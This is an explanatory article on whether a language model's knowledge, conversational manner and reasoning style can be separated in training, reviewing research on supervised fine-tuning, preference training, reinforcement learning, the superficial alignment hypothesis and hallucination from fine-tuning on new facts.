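# Content, style and substance in language models: whether knowledge can be separated from conversation, and reasoning style from reasoning

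## What models learn in training, and what content, style and substance mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns facts about the world, ways of talking to a reader, and ways of working through a problem. All of these are stored in the same set of numbers, the model's weights. Researchers have been trying to separate the three. Some want a model that reasons like an expert but lacks the expert's facts, or one that can still reason after losing certain facts. Others worry that training can produce a model that only sounds like an expert.

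### From next-token prediction to a chat model

Language models predict tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, "participants" might get 8% and "women" 6% after the words "The study found that". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

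In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Trillions of these comparisons produce a base model, which only continues text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training for conversation, correctly named George W. Bush. The base model then went on to the governor of Florida, some executive orders and the calendar for 2009, while Tülu 3 added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

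The training steps between those two kinds of model are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the data for every stage. Ai2 pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web pages and academic papers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example answers. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, Ai2 used about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces, the written steps that a model produces before its final answer. Preference training then used 200,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, to raise the probability of the higher-rated answer.

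In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts rather than copying a given answer, and a checker rewards the attempts whose final answer it accepts. For mathematics the checker compares the result with a reference answer, and for code it runs test cases. Ettinger and colleagues assembled roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage. Some were open-ended chat prompts, for which no program can check the answer, so another language model scored the responses.

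Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term describes where the training text comes from, so distillation can happen at several of these stages. Two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the traces in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so that stage was both SFT and distillation.

A popular shorthand says that each training stage teaches a different thing. In Verma's version (*What Broke & Why*, 2026), SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgment. Adding pretraining as the source of knowledge brings the shorthand close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later tuning mainly selects a format.

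Olmo 3 fits this scheme badly. The later part of its base training, 100 billion tokens, deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so training on the form began before SFT. Preference training, the stage for taste, also improved its mathematics. More SFT on traces from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made Olmo 3 worse. But when Ettinger and colleagues paired that model's answers with poorer ones from a much smaller model and used the pairs for preference training, the larger Olmo 3's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 66.2% to 70.7%.

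Researchers now have better material for studying what a model has learned before any of this tuning. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five small base models and 1,707 copies saved during training, so that researchers can look for the point at which an ability first appears.

### Five properties of one answer

Here is a word problem. A school is taking 140 pupils and 8 adults on a trip, and each coach has 48 seats. How many coaches does the school need?

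One answer reads: "Great question! Let's take this step by step. We have 140 pupils, and 140 ÷ 48 is about 2.9, so we round up to 3. Wait, let me check that. Three coaches have 3 × 48 = 144 seats, and 144 is more than 140, so everyone fits. The school needs 3 coaches."

Another runs: "148 people. Three coaches seat 144. So 4."

The long answer sounds careful and is wrong. The short one is right.

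| Property | Meaning | In the long answer | In the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The particular facts, numbers and claims in a text | 140 pupils, 144 seats, and the false claim that everyone fits | 148 people, 144 seats, 4 coaches |
| Manner | How a model converses: tone, format, length, how it responds to a request | Friendly and talkative | Curt |
| Surface style of reasoning | The visible marks of reasoning, such as length and stock phrases | "Step by step"; "Wait, let me check that" | None |
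| Reasoning procedure | What the steps do, and in what order | Divide, round up, check the seats against the pupils | Add, test three coaches, go up to four |
| Substance | The ability to choose correct steps that fit the problem, shown by results on new problems | Doubtful: the steps leave out the adults | Plausible: the steps fit |

Both answers contain the same check, three times 48. The long answer introduces the check with a phrase and then compares the result with the wrong total. The short answer has no such phrase, but its check works.

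The entries for substance are tentative because a single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about substance. With 130 pupils instead of 140, for example, the method that forgets the adults still gives the correct answer of 3 coaches. Judging substance takes a series of unfamiliar problems, including some chosen so that a bad method fails.

A change in manner can also change the other properties, even though manner looks like the easiest of the five to isolate. Lambert, who describes style as "the manner of the model", illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one warm. Both recommend practice and rest, but only the warm one suggests picking the one or two points that matter most, so the replies differ in advice as well as tone.

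### Where a habit of checking belongs

Most discussions use only two categories, style and content, but a habit of checking one's work fits neither. The habit isn't a fact, since it works for both coaches and chess, or a phrase, as the short answer shows.

Experiments with real models support the same point. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. At first one of them, Qwen-2.5-3B, wrote out its checks in words, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it listed candidate solutions without commenting on them until it found one that worked. It still seems to have been checking them, since stopping at the right candidate takes some comparison with the target, though one could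 also call this plain trial and error.

Gandhi and colleagues also gave the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, worked examples before its reinforcement learning. Examples that showed good habits but reached wrong solutions helped it as much as examples that reached correct ones.

They counted four habits: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the starting point). *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a general reasoning model, makes finer distinctions. Under its labelling rules, finding an error is verification, the change of course that follows is backtracking, and simply moving on to the next computation is neither. These rules classify a step by what it does, but a labeller sees only the written trace and can mistake "let me verify this" for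 verification when no real check takes place.

Researchers' results sound different depending on how they classify such habits. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) count words like "wait" as content, along with the numbers and the final answer, and count reflection and backtracking as structure. Their headline claim is that structure matters and content does not. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) treat both structural and lexical patterns as style, and say in their subtitle that distilled models reason "via stylistic replication". Both papers are largely about procedure, which the first calls structure and the second calls style. Much of the conflict between them comes from these labels, and someone who read only the titles would think that the first paper had found real reasoning passing from teacher to student and the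 second had found only surface imitation.

### What would count as separation

Two properties are separate if someone can change one while the other, measured independently, stays the same. The hard part is measuring them independently. For example, conversational training might raise a base model's score on a quiz. If the base model had been losing marks for rambling past the answer, as Llama did about 2006, the training has changed its manner but may not have changed its knowledge.

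Measures of style can go wrong in the same way. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained programs to tell styles apart using parallel Bible translations, which word the same verses differently. This let them control how much content the styles shared. When each style came with its own verses, a program could identify the style by recognising the verses, and its accuracy dropped when that clue was removed. Programs trained on the same verses in every style did better. A style score may therefore partly measure content if the program that produces it was trained on styles that differed in content.

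People also mean different things by separation. Separation in behaviour concerns only a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it. An example is a model that makes its tone blunter when a user asks, without changing the facts in its answer.

Two properties are separable in the training data if someone can write or alter a text so that it has one without the other. Li and colleagues did this by replacing digits in reasoning traces with random ones without changing the order of the steps, which damages the content but keeps most of the procedure. A model trained on such text won't necessarily keep the two separate.

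Two properties are separate in the weights if different weights, or different patterns in the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes each token), carry them. The evidence for this kind of separation is mixed. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) traces the familiar AI prose style, which is polished, hedged and very regular in structure, to the training that comes after the base model. The method estimates a direction in which the tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. Removing that direction while the tuned model writes weakens the style.

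*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025), however, reports that editing a model's activations to impose a style can make its answers less truthful, because style and truth overlap in the activations. It addresses this by finding the parts of the activations that matter for each and editing them independently. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) starts from the view that style and content are "partially, but not fully, separated". It trains a small set of extra weights to imitate an author while suppressing the directions that carry content, and the resulting imitations come closer to the author's style and copy less of the training text. This improvement suggests that style and content overlap but can be separated to some degree.

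### Two different questions

A model really has both knowledge and a manner, and the first question is whether one can change without the other. The second is whether training can leave a model with the surface style of reasoning, and perhaps even the procedure, but without the substance.

Answering one question does not settle the other. A model might switch between a blunt and a warm tone without losing any facts, yet still forget the adults on the coach. Another might reason soundly even though its facts and tone are so tangled that nobody can change one without changing the other. The two questions also need different tests. The first requires changing the model's manner and measuring its knowledge fairly before and after, while the second requires new problems on which text that only looks like reasoning earns no credit.

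Two papers give grounds for taking the second question seriously. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues observe that small models with impressive gains in mathematics after SFT often stumble when a problem is reworded, and they ask how much of the gain is a better fit to the expected output format. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares reasoning models with students distilled from them, 14 models in all. The teachers' effort rose with how hard people find a problem (a correlation of 0.64). That relation broke down in the students, and the paper concludes that they had picked up only the length of their teachers' traces. However, a student whose effort is poorly matched to a problem's difficulty may still get a fair number of problems right.

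## How training objectives treat content and style

A training objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. None of the objectives used in SFT, preference training and RLVR has separate terms for facts and style. Training still separates the two to some extent, because a style recurs throughout the training data and most facts do not.

### Supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the SFT loss is

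$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the example, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. The sum doesn't distinguish facts from pleasantries or include any check of whether the answer is true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the most basic reason why models state falsehoods with confidence, since the objective trains them to produce a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true.

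Suppose a prompt asks for the date of the Peace of Westphalia, and the example answer is "Great question! It was signed in 1648". Before training, the model gives the opener a probability of 0.02 and, once it reaches the end of the sentence, gives the year a probability of 0.05. The cost of each is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. The opener costs 3.9 nats and the year costs 3.0. (A tokenizer may split either into several tokens, whose costs then add up to the same total.)

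Training pushes up the opening greeting and the year in the same way. If we treat each as a single token, the push on the score that determines its probability $p$ is $1-p$. This is 0.98 for the greeting and 0.95 for the year, so the greeting gets a slightly larger push.

The difference between content and style appears only over many examples. Suppose 3,000 out of 10,000 training answers begin with "Great question!". Training on each of them makes the same words more likely in the same position, whatever the question. Only one answer has 1648, after a question about Westphalia, while others have 1713 for Utrecht or 1815 for Vienna. The years differ, but in all of these answers a specific year comes straight after "signed in". A model can therefore learn to use the greeting and to name a specific year long before it learns which year is correct.

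So the loss sorts material by how often it repeats, not by whether it is factual. Pretraining uses the same loss and teaches facts because a famous date appears in thousands of documents. Length also matters, since a long explanation has far more weight than a four-digit year when the loss is a plain sum over tokens.

Developers can write a loss that treats some tokens differently from others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this to train a model to state how confident it is. Its loss averages over the reasoning and answer tokens separately from the tokens that state the confidence, then balances the two averages with a weight. Incorrect responses count only towards the confidence part, so the model learns to give bad solutions low confidence without learning to produce them. Other methods mask factual tokens, leaving them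 out of the loss. Both approaches require someone to label the tokens by type first.

With the ordinary loss, the wording of training examples can lower a model's accuracy even when their content is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the dataset's own solutions lowered the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%. The dataset's solutions also reach the right answers, so much of the difference probably comes from how the steps are worded and ordered.

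### One score for a whole answer

Preference training starts from pairs of answers, $y_w$ (the one the rater preferred) and $y_l$ (the other). The most common kind of reward model, which Lambert calls a Bradley-Terry model, learns from them to give each answer a score $r$. For one pair the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, it falls to 0.13. The score is a single number for the whole answer. *Reward Modeling* (2025), a blog post on building such a model, explains how: the programmer takes a language model, removes the part that outputs token probabilities, and puts in a layer that reads one number off the end of the answer.

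A rater might prefer "Great question! It was signed in 1648" to "1658". The first answer is correct, friendly, longer and a full sentence. The loss falls if the reward model favours any of these features, and we can't tell from this pair which one the rater preferred. That requires other pairs, such as a friendly wrong answer against a curt right one. If the friendlier answer wins in 70% of all pairs and the more accurate one in only 55%, learning to detect friendliness lowers the loss more than learning to detect accuracy. Raters often do prefer certain styles, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* lists training on what people want to hear among the causes of false answers.

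The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model. It replaces $r$ with how much training has raised the answer's log probability, so the whole answer still gets a single score.

RLVR replaces the rater with a checker. Training maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

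where the model writes the attempt $y$ itself, and $R$ is 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem and training compares each reward with the average. Take the school trip that needs four coaches, and suppose that two attempts out of eight get it right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an attempt shares its weight, including the tokens of a useless remark.

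This leaves the wording of the trace unconstrained. Suppose "Wait, let me check" appears in one of the two right attempts and three of the six wrong ones. The pushes from the right and wrong attempts total +0.75 and −0.75, so they cancel. A check that catches the forgotten adults will turn up more often in right attempts, so training makes it more probable. But an empty phrase that happens to appear in both right attempts also becomes more probable, at least until further attempts average out the coincidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes the general problem of credit assignment, which is that a score given at the end doesn't show which parts of the answer were good.

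### Example answers with facts the model does not know

SFT raises the probability of the year 1648 whether or not the model had learned anything about Westphalia. Several researchers have argued that this teaches a model to guess. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) is an early statement of the argument. A person who demonstrates a task may have information that the model lacks. To imitate the demonstration, the model has to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as the person who had it, without warning that it guessed.

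Goldberg, following a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, argues that the effect of SFT depends on whether the model already knows the answer to a training question. If it does, SFT teaches it to use what it knows. If it doesn't, it may simply memorise that answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to produce answers without knowledge behind them. Trainers can't easily prevent this because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg concludes that reinforcement learning is necessary, since the model then produces its own answers and gets low scores for invented ones.

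One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained with SFT alone made things up less than models also trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model size. A second objection was that if fine-tuning changes all the weights, the model may just learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining.

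Reinforcement learning also helps only if the scoring is right. A checker that gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer makes guessing the better policy, since even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score answers this way. Goldberg suggests scoring a wrong answer well below an admission of ignorance. In *Know When You're Wrong*, reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more accurate but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. SFT on the same tasks raised a standard measure of this ability from 0.806 to 0.879. The SFT data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and its worked solutions came from the model itself, so it largely avoided Goldberg's bad case.

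Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of the guessing argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model short factual questions, each under ten different prompts with repeated sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

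The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. They did harm when training continued. With only unknown facts in the training set, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy on the test facts that the model had known most reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

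A simple equation summarised the runs:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

$k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training, where the coefficients were +3.2 for $k$ and −3.0 for $u$. For example, learning where an obscure place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without the relevant knowledge.

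When half the training examples were unknown to the model, longer training cut its accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know", the model answered fewer than 60% of the test questions but got 61.8% of the ones it answered right, and longer training didn't reduce that accuracy.

True facts that a model has learned poorly can cause the same trouble as new ones. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared training on well-known facts with training on obscure ones. In their most tightly controlled experiment, the training answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but one set of questions was about famous subjects, such as the country of Chrysler, and the other was about little-known ones. The test questions had different answers, so a model could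 not score by repeating the three from training. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on famous subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. For multiple-choice history questions, they sorted the training data by how familiar it was to the model. Llama 7B scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half, 55.6% after training on the less familiar half and 58.8% after training on the whole set, so adding the less familiar facts to the more familiar ones lowered accuracy.

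Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. To answer a question about someone's occupation, a model can use the person's name, or it can use only the word "occupation" and answer "actor". If the model has stored little about the name, the name barely helps predict the answer, so training shifts attention to the type of question. That shift affects every question of that type. Ghosal and colleagues proved this for a very small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and found that Llama 7B did pay less attention to names after training on obscure subjects.

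More recent work casts doubt on the guessing explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 design with newer models. They tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts it already knew but was not fine-tuned on. Its accuracy first rose to 93% as it learned the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed high.

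They then invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names like real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of them. With a million invented places, the city-like names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. Names that were part city and part code caused drops in between. If the model were picking up a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have caused similar drops. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may also place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

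I don't think this rules guessing out.

A habit learned from random codes might apply only to random codes, and the damage seen in 2024 on unrelated kinds of question is still unexplained. But interference between similar names now seems to be a large part of the cause.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the feed-forward layers separately, on equal numbers of known and new facts. Feed-forward layers process each token's representation on its own.

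| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

With attention-only training, the model learned how to answer but almost none of the new facts. This is some of the best evidence that the form of a task and new factual content can be separated in the weights, although the answers were only a word or two long. The result is in slight tension with Ghosal and colleagues' explanation, in which changes to attention cause the damage. The two may still be compatible, because half of this training set was well-known facts, which in their theory counteract those changes.

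A model can also learn new facts while forgetting far fewer old ones. Kaplan and colleagues added a term to the SFT loss that penalises the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of an earlier, frozen copy of itself. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the term, and its score on old facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15.

### A difference of degree

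Developers are usually told that fine-tuning is good for teaching style and bad for teaching facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, began with two experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that seem to confirm this. In one, they rewrote chatbot replies in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate model on each. Another model then matched replies to tones with 96.3% accuracy. In the other, they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. It correctly answered 11% of questions about them.

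But the two tasks differ in much more than style and fact. A tone is one small thing to learn, and every training reply repeats it. The articles contain hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers, and the test uses a format that never appears in the training data. There is also no obvious boundary between style and fact. Writing in British English is close to writing as a British person, which is close to writing as an England footballer, which is close to writing as if England had won a particular World Cup.

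Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these differences one at a time, in nearly 4,000 experiments on two sizes of Gemini 1.5. They kept the amount of training text per fact roughly constant. Several things mattered:

- **Amount.** Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts went from 20 to 4,000.
- **Numbers.** Models learned numerical facts less well than descriptive ones. Their wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude, for example 912 donors where the answer was 578.
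- **Format.** Question-and-answer pairs worked best for most tests, and encyclopedia-style articles worked badly. The pairs won even when the test was to fill a gap in an article.
- **Match with the test.** Models generally did better when the test resembled the training data.
- **Use in reasoning.** Models often failed to use a new fact as one step of a longer argument, even when they could state it in reply to a direct question.

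The subject of the facts made no significant difference. Facts about a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger, were about as hard to learn as facts about a real or fictional entity. Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching a style and teaching facts differ in degree. This agrees with the SFT loss, under which the greeting and the year differed only in how often they were repeated. In practice, much of the gap in difficulty remains because the things people call knowledge tend to be numerous, often numerical, and written up in articles. The experiments used small datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and a model from 2024.

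### Style settles before facts do

If repetition is what separates style from facts, style should settle earlier than facts during a long training run. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues tracked this in German medicine in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026). They continued pretraining eight Qwen models that could already hold a conversation, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of medical text. They saved 18 copies of each model during training and merged each copy with the original model to preserve its ability to converse.

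Multiple-choice medical questions measured knowledge, and a judge model, GPT-5-mini, chose between the adapted and original models' open-ended answers. The judge's preferences reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion training tokens, and the multiple-choice scores did so after 3.5 billion. The models' token usage, measured without a judge, settled after 1.9 billion.

The judge also rated separate qualities of each answer. In the Qwen2.5 family, helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose early and levelled off, while factuality kept rising to the end of training, most clearly in the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. If a hospital stopped training when the judge's preferences levelled off, its model could sound more like a clinician than its knowledge justifies.

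The pattern was weaker in the Qwen3 family, where all the qualities moved much less, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model stayed flat on all of them. Doll and colleagues could compare how quickly the two measures settled in six models. The judge's preferences settled before the multiple-choice scores in five of them, but after in Qwen2.5 1.5B. With so few models, the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the estimates for single models are too uncertain to say how much faster style settles.

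## Whether conversational tuning adds knowledge or only manner

If a recurring style takes less training to learn than scattered facts, a small set of examples might be enough to turn a base model into a chat model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis and states this as a corollary. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the pretraining text contains many ways of writing, and tuning selects the helpful assistant's.

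### A thousand examples

To test the corollary, they fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning.

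Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

When Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. Adding a few examples of a new kind helped much more. LIMA, which was trained only on single questions, failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges in six out of ten test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues to its training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to converse in pretraining, since 30 dialogues seem too few to teach it.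 Later developers used similarly small sets to tune models for reasoning and to turn models trained only on old texts into chat models.

These comparisons measure which responses people prefer to read. They don't show whether LIMA has more or less knowledge than its base model, and many of the prompts, such as requests for advice or a comic sketch, have no single right answer.

### Which words change

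In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token. The tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

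Across 1,000 prompts, the token the tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens at the other positions were mostly openings such as "Thank" and "Here", connecting words such as "However", and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were the base model's own first choices. The two models differed less as an answer went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

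If tuning changes so few tokens, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this on several base models by putting a fixed text before each question, without changing the models' weights. The text, called URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long and contains a general instruction and three sample exchanges in which a chatbot restates the question, lists its points and ends with a summary. Other models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and factuality. URIAL raised the Llama-2-70b base model's average score from 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's tuned version. The smaller Llama-2-7b base model reached 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for its tuned version.

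Tuning sometimes even made a fact harder to retrieve. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the Mistral-7B base model with URIAL gave the new name, while the tuned Mistral answered that the name had not changed. However, the prompted models remained weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues accept that those tasks may still need tuning.

One weakness of the token comparison is that the base model always reads words the tuned model has already chosen. After "To find the total, we first multiply", a base model may well continue correctly, although it might never have started that way. Counting positions also gives every token the same importance. Two answers to the coach problem could agree on 29 tokens out of 30 and differ only in whether the school needs 3 coaches or 4. A later paper on token patterns, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), concludes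 that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested.

### Gains that continue after the style is learned

The corollary does badly on tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. They used between 100 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed. The score $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

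$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. A score can't exceed 100%, so the law must eventually stop holding, but the gains continued well beyond the first few hundred examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes to see what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after only 100 training examples, much as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

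They also tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing the two models' answers to those problems under the LIMA paper's judging instructions, chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. A preference test like the LIMA paper's can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

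In their other experiment, on new knowledge, they collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. For one event, the questions were which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus) and who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already tuned on multi-step questions that contained none of this news.

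| How the model got the news | Base: direct question | Base: two-step question | Tuned first: direct question | Tuned first: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| The event placed in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb and use new facts. Part of the advantage probably has a simpler cause. The tuned model was already 24 points ahead on direct questions before either model had seen the news, so it may just have been better at answering in the expected form. Its 37-point lead on two-step questions with the event in the prompt is harder to explain this way. The tuning seems to have taught or brought out a procedure of recalling the event and then taking the next step.

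Neither experiment shows where the ability came from. A rising mathematics score could mean that the model is learning to reason, or that it is more reliably using what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can add facts. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned up to a million invented places that way, but how much ordinary conversational tuning adds is still an open question.

### How far restyling goes

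Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part on its own. They froze every layer of the Llama-2 base models except the last, which produces the token probabilities, and trained that layer to reproduce the chat models' probabilities. The frozen layers relate the words of a problem to each other. The new last layer can only pick different tokens from the same internal processing, which is what they mean by restyling.

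| Test | Size | Base | Base, restyled | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The restyled models did as well as the chat models on tests of safety and toxicity. Chen and colleagues found that restyling recovered, on average, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

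One example shows what the restyled model still got wrong. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The base model just added the three prices per dozen and got \$203. The restyled model began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The chat model followed the same plan and got the right total, \$694.

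Restyling changed the procedure here as well as the manner. The base model's procedure was wrong, while the restyled model's was right apart from an addition error. A few stock words at the start apparently led the model to use a procedure it already had available. This makes the 58% ambiguous, because it includes better procedures as well as better presentation.

### Measuring the information that tuning adds

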